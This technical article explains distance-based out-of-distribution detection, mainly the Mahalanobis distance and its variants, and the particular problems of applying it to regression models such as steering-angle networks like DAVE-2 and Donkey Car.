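# Distance-based out-of-distribution detection for regression models such as steering angle prediction

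## What does it mean for a steering model to meet an unfamiliar input?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising when a trained model receives an input from a different distribution than its training data. Researchers have developed it mostly for classifiers, which pick one category from a fixed list. A regression model instead outputs a number or a vector of numbers, such as the distance to an obstacle, the position of a runway in a camera image, or the angle of a steering wheel. A steering model returns an angle for any image of the right size, even a photograph of a kitchen, and the angle alone doesn't show that the image was unfamiliar. Distance-based methods therefore compare the network's internal response to a new input with its responses to the training data, and treat a large distance as a sign that the input is OOD.

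### DAVE-2, a network that steers

Steering is a convenient case because the target, the quantity the model learns to predict, is a single number. The best-known example is Nvidia's DAVE-2, which Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) describe in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*. It is a convolutional neural network (one that slides small filters across an image) with nine layers and about 250,000 adjustable parameters. It takes one image from a front-facing camera and outputs 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. The team chose the inverse because r becomes infinite on a straight road, whereas 1/r passes smoothly through zero from left turns (negative) to right turns (positive). DAVE-2 uses 1/r in place of the steering angle, which other networks predict directly.

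By March 2016 the team had collected about 72 hours of human driving, and they kept only the frames in which the driver was staying in a lane. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the mean squared error, the average of (f(x) − y)² over all frames, where f(x) is the network's output for image x and y is the human's command. On a typical drive in New Jersey, the trained network steered the car about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. The successor system, PilotNet, still performs regression, but it outputs a trajectory, which is a vector of numbers, instead of a steering command. By mid-2020 it averaged about 500 km of highway driving between human takeovers, according to *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020).

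The prediction that minimises squared error is the average of the commands that drivers gave in similar views. This average does not show how many examples went into it, or whether there were any. When Bojarski and colleagues gave DAVE-2 a picture of a forest with no road, the first two layers produced mostly noise, whereas for an unpaved road they had clearly outlined its edges. The remaining layers still turn that noise into a turning radius.

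A classifier gives some signal, though a poor one, that an input is unfamiliar. Its last step, the softmax, converts raw scores into class probabilities that sum to one, and a top probability of 0.55 looks shakier than one of 0.98. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, count this top probability among the most competitive OOD scores, but they criticise the whole approach because a classifier that knows only cats and dogs may label an aeroplane with great confidence. DAVE-2 outputs a single number, with no class probability to inspect. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes the same hazard in a regression network for aircraft landing, where the image looks valid and the output looks confident, but the internal features that the output depends on are missing.

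### Feature vectors and the Mahalanobis distance

A feature vector, h(x), is the list of activations in one hidden layer for an input x, usually the last layer before the output. In a typical steering network, the output is a weighted sum of these features plus a constant, w·h(x) + b. The small network that hobbyists use on the Donkey Car, a 1:10 scale self-driving kit, has 50 features in this layer and one steering output. The feature vector can therefore move in 49 independent directions without changing the steering command. This means an input's features can be far from those of every training example while the predicted angle is ordinary. A distance in feature space is meant to detect the differences that the weighted sum discards.

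Ordinary straight-line distance is a crude choice, because features vary by different amounts and tend to vary together. The covariance of two features is the average product of their deviations from their means: positive if they rise and fall together, near zero if they have no linear relation. The covariance matrix Σ holds the variance of each feature on its diagonal and the covariances elsewhere. With μ for the mean feature vector, the Mahalanobis distance is

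D(x) = √[ (h(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ) ]

In a made-up example, a network has two features, each with mean 3 and variance 1 over the training images, and their covariance is 0.8. Two new images, A and B, have features (5, 5) and (5, 1). Both are a straight-line distance of 2.83 from the training mean. But the training data spread widely along the diagonal where both features rise together (standard deviation 1.34) and narrowly across it (0.45). Dividing each image's distance by the standard deviation in its direction gives D = 2.1 for A and D = 6.3 for B. Each of B's features is only two standard deviations from its mean, but the combination hardly ever occurs in training.

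Many papers drop the square root, and some flip the sign so that a high score means a familiar input. The centre μ is harder to choose, because classification methods use one centre per class and steering angle prediction has no classes.

Li and colleagues also argue strongly that a large distance is not the same as being OOD. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats' because the training task hadn't required the network to tell the two apart, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from familiar images barely better than chance. The argument should also apply to steering, since training a network only to steer does little to make it encode strange aspects of a scene that don't affect steering.

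### Covariate, target and concept shift

"A different distribution" can mean several things, and distance-based detection handles some of them better than others. *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos, 2021) gives formal definitions for driving systems. Let P(x) be the distribution of images, P(y) the distribution of targets, and P(y|x) the distribution of the correct target given the image.

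In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) stays the same. The standard example is a model trained on daylight images and used at night, when the same bend still requires the same steering angle. Fog and camera blur also cause covariate shift. Input distances suit this kind of shift best, provided the features respond to the change.

Target shift means that P(y) changes while the distribution of images for any given target stays the same. One example is a road with sharper bends than those in the training data, and the way steering datasets are filtered can make this shift more likely. In *DDD20 End-to-End Event Camera Driving Dataset*, Hu, Binas and colleagues (2020) removed every frame whose steering angle exceeded three standard deviations from both the training and test data, on the grounds that such frames mostly show manoeuvres like pulling off the road. The steering angles in their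 evaluation data have a standard deviation of 11°, so a hairpin bend would be new to their network, and their reported error doesn't measure how well the network would handle one.

A distance on images can sometimes detect target shift. A hairpin looks different from a gentle curve, so its features may well fall outside the familiar region. If only the proportions change, say to twice as many moderate bends as before, each image remains familiar and no image-by-image distance will flag the change. Cai and colleagues warn for this reason that detectors which ignore the model's output can miss shifts in the output distribution. Such a change in proportions may be harmless. Nvidia's team trained DAVE-2 on a larger share of curves than occurs on real roads, to counter a bias towards driving straight.

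Concept shift is the awkward case: P(x) stays the same and P(y|x) changes, so the same view calls for a different angle. Speed can do this. A fast car has to start turning earlier than a slow one, because the wheels take time to respond and inertia works against the turn. Tampuu, Roosild and Uduste (2024), in *The Effects of Speed and Delays on Test-Time Performance*, drove Donkey Cars around a 17-metre track at about 0.7 and 1.1 metres per second, with networks that received one frame at a time. The network that had learned from slow driving hit the walls 0 times at its own speed and 10 times at the higher one, where it turned too late. The network that had learned from fast driving went from 2 collisions to 16 when it drove slowly and cut the corners. (The article gives these counts per ten laps; Roosild (2022), in *Driving Speed as a Hidden Factor Behind Distribution Shift*, the thesis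 behind it, gives the same counts for two trials of ten laps.)

An input distance cannot detect pure concept shift, in which the correct angle changes but the distribution of images does not. Any score computed from the images then has the same distribution in both conditions, so it cannot separate them better than chance. Real cases are rarely this pure. The fast recordings contained a little motion blur, which a sensitive distance might detect, though Roosild did not measure distances for the single-frame networks because he expected no difference. If the network instead receives three consecutive frames, the change between frames reveals the speed, so the input becomes unfamiliar in addition to the shift in the correct angle.

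### Scores, thresholds and how to judge them

A detector gives each input a score, here a distance, and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold. Researchers evaluate a detector by comparing its scores on OOD inputs with its scores on new inputs from the training distribution.

The most common summary is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher score than a random familiar one, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. Suppose four familiar images score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and two OOD images score 3.5 and 5. The OOD image scores higher in seven of the eight possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.875.

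The AUROC is computed without choosing a threshold, but a detector in a car needs one. The false positive rate at 95% detection uses a threshold that flags 95% of the OOD inputs and measures the share of familiar inputs flagged as well. In the small example, catching both OOD images means also flagging the familiar image that scored 4, a false positive rate of 25%. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) uses the measure in this sense. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) uses nearly the same name for the reverse, the share of OOD inputs accepted when the detector accepts 95% of familiar ones. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) points out that these are different metrics and that some papers never state which they mean. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a medical imaging benchmark, still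 mixes the two conventions by counting OOD inputs as the positive class but setting its threshold where 95% of the familiar data pass.

A detector with a good AUROC can still perform badly at a particular threshold. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested a detector called ODIN on an image classifier, using one threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of familiar images. ODIN missed 4% of the OOD images from one dataset but 51% from another, which contained photographs of house numbers, even though its AUROC on the second dataset was 0.90. DAVE-2 processes 30 frames per second, so a 5% false positive rate would produce one or two false alarms every second. This is why vehicle monitors calibrate their thresholds and accumulate evidence over many frames. For safety work, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, want the requirement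 specified in advance as a maximum false positive rate at a stated detection rate.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

Both measures test whether a detector can tell new inputs from old ones, but a passenger would rather know whether the steering angle is wrong. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) call an input out-of-model-scope when the model gets it wrong, whatever the input's origin, and argue that a safety monitor should catch such inputs. Applying this definition to a continuous target requires someone to choose an error tolerance, such as 5°, because a predicted angle is almost never exactly right.

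A model can be right on unfamiliar inputs and wrong on familiar ones. When Guérin and colleagues brightened test images by a factor of two, their classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, so a detector that rejected every brightened image would have discarded mostly correct answers. Hu and colleagues found that their network predicted the small corrections on straight roads poorly. These images are very familiar, but drivers make the corrections only now and then, and no single frame shows when the next one will come. The errors are small in degrees, but distance from the training data cannot predict them.

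The terminology here is also unsettled. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) keep Guérin's term and discuss it alongside OOD monitoring and a check that the system is within its specified operating conditions, such as weather or location. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* uses almost the same term for inputs that fail to activate the features the network relies on. That definition describes the network's internals and does not directly describe its error.

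Testing whether a score tracks error is a separate task that requires the correct steering angles. One can check whether inputs with higher scores have larger errors, or withhold the predictions with the highest scores and see whether the error on the rest falls. The second method is selective prediction, in which the model gives an output only when the score is below a threshold.

The Donkey Car networks that received three frames show how far distance and steering error can diverge. For the network trained on fast driving, Roosild measured an average Mahalanobis distance, to the nearest of three cluster centres, of 16.1 on familiar data and 100.4 on slow driving. Pooling this network with its slow-trained counterpart gave an AUROC of 0.9998. Yet the fast-trained network's mean absolute steering error barely changed, from 0.0612 to 0.0614. The slow-trained network's distance rose less, from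 16.6 to 65.9, but its error rose much more, from 0.089 to 0.130. Tampuu and colleagues attribute the fast-trained network's stable error to luck, because all their networks steered too gently and slow driving needs gentler steering. On the track, the fast-trained network collided 8 times at the fast speed and 19 times at the slow one, so the greater distance did correspond to a real problem that the error on recorded data did not show.

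## How do class-centre distances detect unfamiliar inputs in classification?

The labels in a classification dataset divide the training images into groups, and the mean feature vector of each group can serve as its centre. Lee et al. (2018) built an OOD detector from these centres in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. It works on any normally trained softmax classifier and treats an input as familiar if its features lie close to the centre of at least one class.

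### One mean per class, one shared covariance

Fitting the detector takes a single pass over the training data. The centre of class c is the average feature vector of its N_c training images:

μ_c = (1/N_c) · sum of h(xᵢ) over the images i in class c

Next comes the covariance. Each feature vector has the centre of its own class subtracted from it, and all N deviations go into one matrix:

Σ = (1/N) · sum of (h(xᵢ) − μ_c)(h(xᵢ) − μ_c)ᵀ over all images i, where c is the class of image i

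This matrix measures the spread within classes, so wide gaps between classes do not inflate it. The score of a new input is its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest centre:

S(x) = the smallest value, over all classes c, of D_c² = (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

Suppose a network has two features and two equally common classes, with centres at (−2, 0) and (2, 0). Within each class, the first feature has variance 1, the second has variance 0.25, and the two are uncorrelated. An input at (2, 0.25) has a squared distance of 0²/1 + 0.25²/0.25 = 0.25 from the second centre and 16.25 from the first. Its score is the smaller of these, 0.25. An input at (0, 1.5) is equally far from both centres, so its score is 2²/1 + 1.5²/0.25 = 4 + 9 = 13. Most of this comes from the second feature, which varies less within each class.

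### Why a softmax suggests Gaussian classes

The score suits data in which each class forms a Gaussian cloud (a bell curve in many dimensions) and all the clouds have the same covariance. Lee and colleagues argue for this model by showing that it leads to a softmax. Under the model, the density of class c at a feature vector h is proportional to exp(−½D_c²). If β_c is the share of class c in the data, Bayes' rule gives the probability of the class as

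P(c | h) = β_c exp(−½D_c²) / sum over all classes k of β_k exp(−½D_k²)

Multiplying out the squared distance gives

−½D_c² = −½ hᵀΣ⁻¹h + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹h − ½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels from the numerator and denominator. This leaves a softmax over the linear scores w_c·h + b_c, with w_c = Σ⁻¹μ_c and b_c = −½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c + log β_c. An ordinary classifier's output layer has this form.

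OOD detection needs the cancelled term, which grows as the features move far out in any direction. In the two-class example, the probability of the second class is 1/(1 + exp(−4h₁)), where h₁ is the first feature, so it does not depend on the second feature. The points (2, 0.25) and (2, 1.5) therefore both get a probability of 0.9997, but their distance scores are 0.25 and 9.

Gaussian classes lead to a softmax, but so do many other distributions, because multiplying every class density by the same function of h leaves the class probabilities unchanged. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest only that the features may be Gaussian. As evidence, they assigned each test image to the class with the nearest centre. With a 34-layer ResNet, a common type of convolutional network, this method matched the accuracy of the softmax on three datasets. The result supports the placement of the centres, but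 it tests the Gaussian model only in the region of feature space where familiar images lie, and an OOD score depends on how the model behaves outside it.

### Perturbed inputs and weighted layers

The full method has two additions. Before scoring an image, the detector finds its nearest centre ĉ and shifts every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that reduces the distance to that centre:

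x̂ = x − ε · sign(gradient of D_ĉ² with respect to x)

The method then scores the shifted image x̂ in place of x. The shift moves both familiar and unfamiliar images towards a centre, but in the experiments it left the two groups further apart. The other addition is to repeat the procedure at several layers of the network, with separate centres and a separate covariance matrix for each. The final score is a weighted sum of the layer scores, with weights set by a logistic regression fitted to validation images.

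Lee and colleagues tested each piece on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes such as aeroplane, cat and truck. The OOD images showed house numbers and came from the SVHN dataset. The miss rate in the table is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

| Score | Miss rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
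| Top softmax probability | 68% | 0.899 |
| ODIN | 13% | 0.967 |
| Mahalanobis distance alone | 45% | 0.939 |
| Distance with perturbed input | 8% | 0.983 |
| Distance with weighted layers | 9% | 0.984 |
| Distance with both | 4% | 0.991 |

The distance alone performed clearly worse than ODIN, a softmax score with its own input perturbation. With both additions, the method beat ODIN on all 18 combinations of network, training set and OOD set. The gap was especially wide for a DenseNet (another convolutional design) trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. There, ODIN missed 59% of photographs of scenes such as rooms, while the full distance method missed 9%.

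These figures somewhat overstate how well the method would work in use. Lee and colleagues chose ε and the layer weights using validation images from the same OOD dataset that they then tested on, and such images would not be available in practice. When they instead tuned with adversarial images, which are familiar images with small changes designed to cause errors, the detector on a CIFAR-100 ResNet missed 58% of the house numbers, up from 8%. ODIN missed 88% under the same conditions, so the distance method still did better, though few people would consider its miss rate acceptable.

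### Neural collapse

Class centres are informative because trained classifiers tend to gather their features tightly around them. Papyan and colleagues first described this tendency, called neural collapse, in the last phase of training, and Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, set out its four parts:

- The features of each class shrink towards the class mean.
- The class means move to equal distances from the overall mean and spread out as widely as they can. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two of them approaches −1/(C − 1), so three classes form an equilateral triangle and four a regular tetrahedron.
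- The output layer's weights for each class line up with the mean of that class.
- The classifier ends up choosing the class with the nearest mean.

Complete collapse is rare in practice, but a looser version is enough for OOD detection. If the features of every familiar input lie within ε of their own class mean, and any two means are K apart with ε less than K/2, then a familiar input's features are close to one mean and at least K − ε from all the others. Familiar inputs therefore occupy a few small balls in a large feature space, and the detector misses an OOD input only if its features fall in or near one of those balls.

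Kim and Yoon measured each image's distances to all the class means in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Familiar images were close to one mean and much farther from the rest, at roughly similar distances. OOD images were fairly far from every mean, and no mean was clearly the closest. Their detector, MahaVar, therefore takes the distance to the nearest mean and adds a term for the variance of the distances to all the means.

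Collapse only partly explains why these distances work. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, cite earlier findings that collapse often appears on training images but not on test images, so new familiar inputs can be more scattered than the training clusters suggest. The regular arrangement of means also needs at least C − 1 features for C classes. ImageNet, the standard large photograph dataset, has 1,000 classes, but ViT-B, a widely used transformer network, has only 768 features, so its class means cannot form the full pattern. Tight clusters also don't prevent unfamiliar inputs from landing among familiar ones, as the unfamiliar dogs did among the cats in Li and colleagues' experiment. Regression networks show a related collapse, but onto a continuous subspace instead of separate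 points.

### Networks that learn their centres

A network can also learn its centres directly. Each class gets a prototype p_c, a point in feature space that training adjusts along with the rest of the network, and the class probabilities depend on the distances to these points:

P(c | h) = exp(−‖h − p_c‖²) / sum over all classes k of exp(−‖h − p_k‖²)

Training pulls the features of each class towards its own prototype and pushes them away from the other prototypes. This encourages collapse directly instead of leaving it to arise as a by-product. The distance to the nearest prototype can then serve as an OOD score without a separate pass over the training data.

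However, the class probabilities of such a network are no more reliable for unfamiliar inputs than those of an ordinary softmax, because expanding the squares produces a term ‖h‖² that is common to all classes and cancels as before. With prototypes at (−2, 0) and (2, 0), an input at (10, 10) has squared distances of 244 and 164. The difference of 80 makes the second class practically certain even though the input is far from both prototypes, so a detector has to use the distance itself.

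A collapsed classifier's output weights line up with the class means, and it assigns each input to the class with the nearest mean, so an ordinary network comes to behave more like a prototype network. Lee and colleagues used this to add new classes to a trained classifier by computing each new class's mean and updating the shared covariance, without training the network further. Learned prototypes, in contrast, require control over training. Many of the best classifiers are first trained on very large datasets, some of them private, and Müller and Hein (2025) note in *Mahalanobis++* that retraining these networks is usually not feasible.

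### OOD inputs close to the training classes

How well the distance works depends heavily on how much the new inputs differ from the training data. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) compare two tasks for a network trained on CIFAR-100. Images of house numbers are far-OOD because they look very different from the training images. CIFAR-10 images are near-OOD because they also show things like animals and vehicles, but from different classes. At the time, the best detectors of any kind reached an AUROC of about 0.99 on the house numbers and 0.85 on the CIFAR-10 images.

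*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) explains the weakness by splitting the squared distance into contributions from perpendicular directions in feature space. With a CIFAR-100 network and CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, the OOD images differed from familiar images in the 120 directions with the largest variance. The remaining directions showed no such difference but still added to the total distance, and the AUROC was only 0.75.

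A simulation in the same paper illustrates the problem with 1,024 independent features, each with standard deviation 0.25. Only the first feature differs between classes, with means of −1 and 1. OOD points have a first feature around −3 or 3, eight standard deviations from the nearest class, which adds 64 to their squared distance. But the other 1,023 features contribute about 1,023 to the squared distance of every point, give or take 45. This random variation makes the extra 64 hard to detect, and the AUROC was 0.83, even though the first feature alone would have identified the OOD points without error.

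The proposed remedy is the relative Mahalanobis distance. It fits one more Gaussian to all the training features together, ignoring the labels, and subtracts the squared distance to it:

R(x) = the smallest value, over all classes c, of D_c² − D_0²

Here D_0 is the Mahalanobis distance computed from the mean and covariance of all the data. Apart from constants, −½(D_c² − D_0²) is the logarithm of the ratio of class c's density to the density of the data as a whole. In directions that do not distinguish the classes, the two Gaussians are nearly identical, so their contributions cancel. The AUROC rose to 1 in the simulation, from 0.75 to 0.81 on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, and from 0.53 to 0.69 on DNA sequences from unknown bacteria.

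The subtraction helps when an input is unusual in the features that separate the classes, but hurts when it is unusual in the features they share. In the two-class example, the overall Gaussian has its mean at (0, 0) and variances of 5 and 0.25. The point (0, 1.5), between the classes, scores 13 − 9 = 4, while the familiar point (2, 0.25) scores 0.25 − 1.05 = −0.8. But the point (2, 1.5) also scores 9 − 9.8 = −0.8, even though it is three standard deviations out on the second feature, because the subtraction cancels the only feature on which it is unusual.

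The overall Gaussian alone detects near-OOD inputs poorly. Ren and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.53 for it on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, hardly better than chance, so nearly all of the useful information on this task came from the class labels.

Better features can make the correction unnecessary. Fort and colleagues further trained transformers on CIFAR-100 after they had been pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger photograph collection. The plain distance then scored 0.96 at separating CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 images, about the same as the researchers scored when sorting the images by eye. When Ren and colleagues tested such a transformer, the plain distance scored 0.944 and the relative distance 0.931.

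### Too few samples for the covariance

Networks often have one or two thousand features in the last layer. A covariance matrix for 2,048 features contains about 2.1 million separate numbers, and CIFAR-10 offers 5,000 training images per class to estimate them from. In a simulation for *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022) drew training and test points from the same Gaussian in 2,000 dimensions and fitted the mean and covariance to the training points. The test points lay markedly further from the fitted mean than the training points did. By chance, the training points vary less in some directions than the Gaussian does. The distance divides by that variance, so it exaggerates how unusual a new point is in those directions.

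Because of this effect, OOD inputs that are only moderately unusual go undetected. In the simulation, OOD inputs were detectable only beyond a distance of about 62 with 5,000 training points, and about 50 with 20,000. The training points have a typical distance of √2000, or about 45, in both cases. The threshold should therefore be set using familiar images that were not used to fit the covariance. Distances measured on the training images are too small, so a threshold based on them would flag many ordinary inputs.

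Pooling the classes, as Lee and colleagues do, multiplies the data available for estimating the covariance by the number of classes, but that isn't always enough. In another simulation, with two classes of 1,000 points each and 2,000 features, Maciejewski and colleagues found that even the pooled distance did no better than chance. A method that compares the density of points around an input with the density around its neighbours still scored above 0.8 on the same data.

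Another remedy is to add a constant to every entry on the diagonal of the covariance matrix, which stops directions with tiny variance from dominating the distance. *COMBOOD* (2026) does this, though with one mean for all the data. As the constant grows, the result approaches straight-line distance. This may not hurt detection, since straight-line distance beat the Mahalanobis distance on some of Maciejewski and colleagues' image benchmarks.

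### Feature length, layer and training

Real features can also break the Gaussian assumption by varying too much in length. Müller and Hein tested SwinV2-B, a transformer that classifies ImageNet photographs with 87.1% accuracy. With the Mahalanobis distance, it missed 58% of the images in NINCO, an OOD set that people had checked by hand for stray ImageNet objects. An older transformer with 84.5% accuracy missed only 31%. The difference came from the lengths of the feature vectors, ‖h(x)‖. They varied about as much as the Gaussian model predicts in the older network but far more in SwinV2-B, both within and between classes, so one shared covariance matrix fitted SwinV2-B's classes badly.

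As a result, the score partly measured the length of the feature vector. Inputs with short vectors got small distances whether they were familiar or not. Very plain images tend to produce short vectors, so the detector can accept a black picture as a familiar photograph. On SwinV2-B, the distance failed 10 of 17 tests with simple artificial images, such as noise or a single colour, where failing means missing at least 10% of the images.

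Müller and Hein's fix is to divide each feature vector by its length before computing the centres, the covariance and the distance. With this change, SwinV2-B failed none of the 17 tests, and its miss rate on NINCO fell from 58% to 31%. Across 44 ImageNet networks and five OOD datasets, the average miss rate fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. Three networks got slightly worse, including two whose feature lengths were already well behaved.

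A network's training can matter more than its design. With the plain distance, one standard ResNet-50 in that comparison had a miss rate of 49.5%, while another, trained to pull images of the same class together, had a miss rate of 95.5%, about what random scores would produce. Normalisation lowered that to 44.5%. The amount of training matters too. As Ren and colleagues trained their network on bacterial DNA, its test accuracy rose from 82% to 86% between two checkpoints, but the AUROC of the plain distance fell from 0.66 to 0.53, so the most accurate version of a network may be a worse detector.

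The best choice of layer is also unsettled. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, earlier layers often separated OOD images better than the last one did, so they combined several. In a later comparison in *BootOOD* (2025), on a 200-class version of ImageNet, combining layers did worse. The plain distance reached an AUROC of 0.62 on near-OOD and 0.75 on far-OOD images, while the version that combines layers reached 0.54 and 0.69. According to Müller and Hein, researchers have mostly gone back to using the last layer alone.

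### Standing among rivals in 2025 and 2026

The normalised distance is a leading method, though the original no longer is. In Müller and Hein's comparison of 44 networks, the normalised distance had an average miss rate of 34.9% and was the best method on 30 of the networks. Normalising the relative distance helped less, and its average was 38.9%. ViM, the best earlier method outside the Mahalanobis family, averaged 41.9%, about the same as the original distance. ViM combines the class scores with a measure of how much of the feature vector lies outside the main directions of the training data. Distance to the nearest training examples averaged 48.9%, and the top softmax probability averaged 52.7%.

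The normalised distance is less competitive on smaller datasets. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores on networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and similar collections. On one convolutional network, normalisation improved the distance in 93% of comparisons, but the normalised distance was still rarely among the best scores. Scores based on the raw class outputs did best on that network for OOD images close to the training data, and scores based on the geometry of the features caught up as the images became more different. Methods that rely on class centres or class boundaries ranked higher when the features had collapsed more. In their ImageNet tests, the normalised distance was the best score in 34% of cases, more often than any other score, while the plain distance was best in 6%.

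The hardest recent test is by Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*. They found 655 OOD images in ImageNet's own validation set that the dataset's builders had wrongly assigned to one of its 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb (a small striped fish) labelled as an electric ray. They ran 21 detectors on eight classifiers, and a normalised Mahalanobis score, plain or relative, came first on six of the classifiers. The lowest miss rate for any pairing of detector and classifier was 64.4%.

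## Why does the method break when the target is continuous?

Lee and colleagues' method needs many images with the same label to estimate each class centre. Steering angles are real numbers, and even in a long recording few frames have exactly the same one. If we treat every distinct angle as a class and each class has only one member, each centre is that member's own feature vector, and the deviation from it is zero. The shared covariance matrix is then all zeros and has no inverse, so the Mahalanobis distance is undefined.

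One fix is to group the angles into bins. Another is to let the centre vary with the angle (a target-conditional centre). The quickest fix, though cruder, is to ignore the target and measure the distance to a single mean of all the training features.

### Doing without labels

For classifiers, replacing the distance to the nearest class centre with the distance to one overall mean can make little difference to detection. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, compared the two on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the OOD images, and both reached an AUROC of 0.939.

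To find out why, they split the squared distance by direction, as Ren and colleagues later did:

D² = sum over all directions i of yᵢ² / λᵢ

Here yᵢ is the input's deviation from the mean along direction i, and λᵢ is the variance of the training data along it. The network had 512 such directions. A simple classifier was as accurate with only the nine highest-variance directions as with all of them (94.1%), but just 20.5% accurate with the other 503. Those 503 minor directions were nevertheless better for OOD detection. With class centres, they alone reached an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.88 for the nine major ones.

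The single mean did worse in harder tests. Kamoi and Kobayashi used another network trained on CIFAR-10 to score scene photographs from a dataset they had not used for tuning. The class centres gave an AUROC of 0.98 and the single mean gave 0.93. On Ren and colleagues' near-OOD task, a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data hardly beat chance. Losing the class labels seems to matter little when OOD images look very different from the training data, but a great deal when they look similar.

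The features vary with the steering angle, so their distance from a single mean includes that variation. These experiments don't test this added difficulty.

### One mean for every angle

In a made-up example, a steering network's features vary in two uncorrelated directions. One direction determines the predicted angle, and the other has no effect on it. Over the training data, the predicted angle has a mean of 0° and a standard deviation of 11°. This standard deviation matches Hu and colleagues' evaluation data, but the made-up training set keeps its sharp turns.

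A valid image of a 44° turn is four standard deviations out in the first direction and average in the second, so its squared distance is 4² + 0² = 16. A strange image, perhaps one with a reflection across the windscreen, for which the network predicts 0°, is average in the first direction but three standard deviations out in the second. Its squared distance is 0² + 3² = 9, so the detector ranks the valid turn as stranger. Any threshold low enough to flag the reflection also flags every image with a predicted angle of more than 33° to the left or right.

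The same thing happens with any number of features, provided the output is a weighted sum of them. The squared distance to the overall mean then always splits into two parts:

D²(x) = (ŷ − m)² / s² + Q(x)

Here ŷ is the prediction for x, and m and s² are the mean and variance of the predictions over the training data. Q(x), which is never negative, measures how unusual the features are given the prediction. A prediction four standard deviations from the mean therefore scores at least 16, even if the image is ordinary.

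How much this matters depends on the size of Q. With d features and an invertible covariance matrix, Q averages d − 1 over the training data. The Donkey Car network has 50 features, so Q averages 49, with a standard deviation of about 10 if the features are Gaussian. The 16 that a sharp turn adds would still stand out a little. With 512 Gaussian features, Q averages 511 with a standard deviation of about 32, so both the turn and the reflection would be hard to notice. The angle dominates the score when the features vary in only a few directions, or when the method ignores most of them.

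### A mean with no data around it

The overall mean can also fall in a part of feature space that contains no training data. Suppose a training set contains only bends, half around 20° to the left and half around 20° to the right, with a standard deviation of 2° within each half. The mean is 0° and the overall standard deviation is about 20°, so a typical training image, at 20°, has a squared distance of about 1. A straight road, which is absent from the training set, can land exactly on the mean and score 0, the lowest possible score, even though it may be the least familiar road in the test. With a separate centre for each half, the straight road would be ten standard deviations from both centres and score 100.

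Real steering data seldom look like this, since straight driving dominates most recordings. Hu and colleagues randomly discarded 70% of the frames with angles between −5° and 5°, and many still remained. The problem is more plausible in directions other than the angle. For example, a network trained only on bright days and dark nights might place dusk between them, near the mean.

Curved features have the same effect. If the training features lie along a horseshoe-shaped curve, their mean falls in the empty space inside it. Later studies of regression collapse show that trained regressors do produce curved features.

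### Distance-based surprise adequacy

Some classification methods use no centres but still rely on classes. In *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) argued that a good test set for a neural network should range from inputs much like the training data to very different ones. To help engineers choose such inputs, they measured how surprising each input is. Their distance-based surprise adequacy is a ratio of two distances between feature vectors.

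The calculation starts from the class that the network predicts for the new input x. Among the training examples with the same predicted class, let x_a be the one closest to x. Then, among the training examples with any other predicted class, let x_b be the one closest to x_a. The score is

DSA(x) = ‖h(x) − h(x_a)‖ / ‖h(x_a) − h(x_b)‖

The score divides an input's distance from its nearest example of the same class by the gap to the next class. Suppose this distance is 2 for two inputs, but the gap is 8 for the first and 2.5 for the second. Their scores are 0.25 and 0.8. The second input is more surprising because it has moved most of the way towards another class.

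The ratio's denominator depends on there being another class, and a steering network has none. Kim and colleagues use the ratio only for classifiers and a likelihood-based version for steering. They also argue more generally that, without class boundaries, a new input can be far from a training input and still lie in a crowded part of feature space, so a large distance doesn't guarantee surprise.

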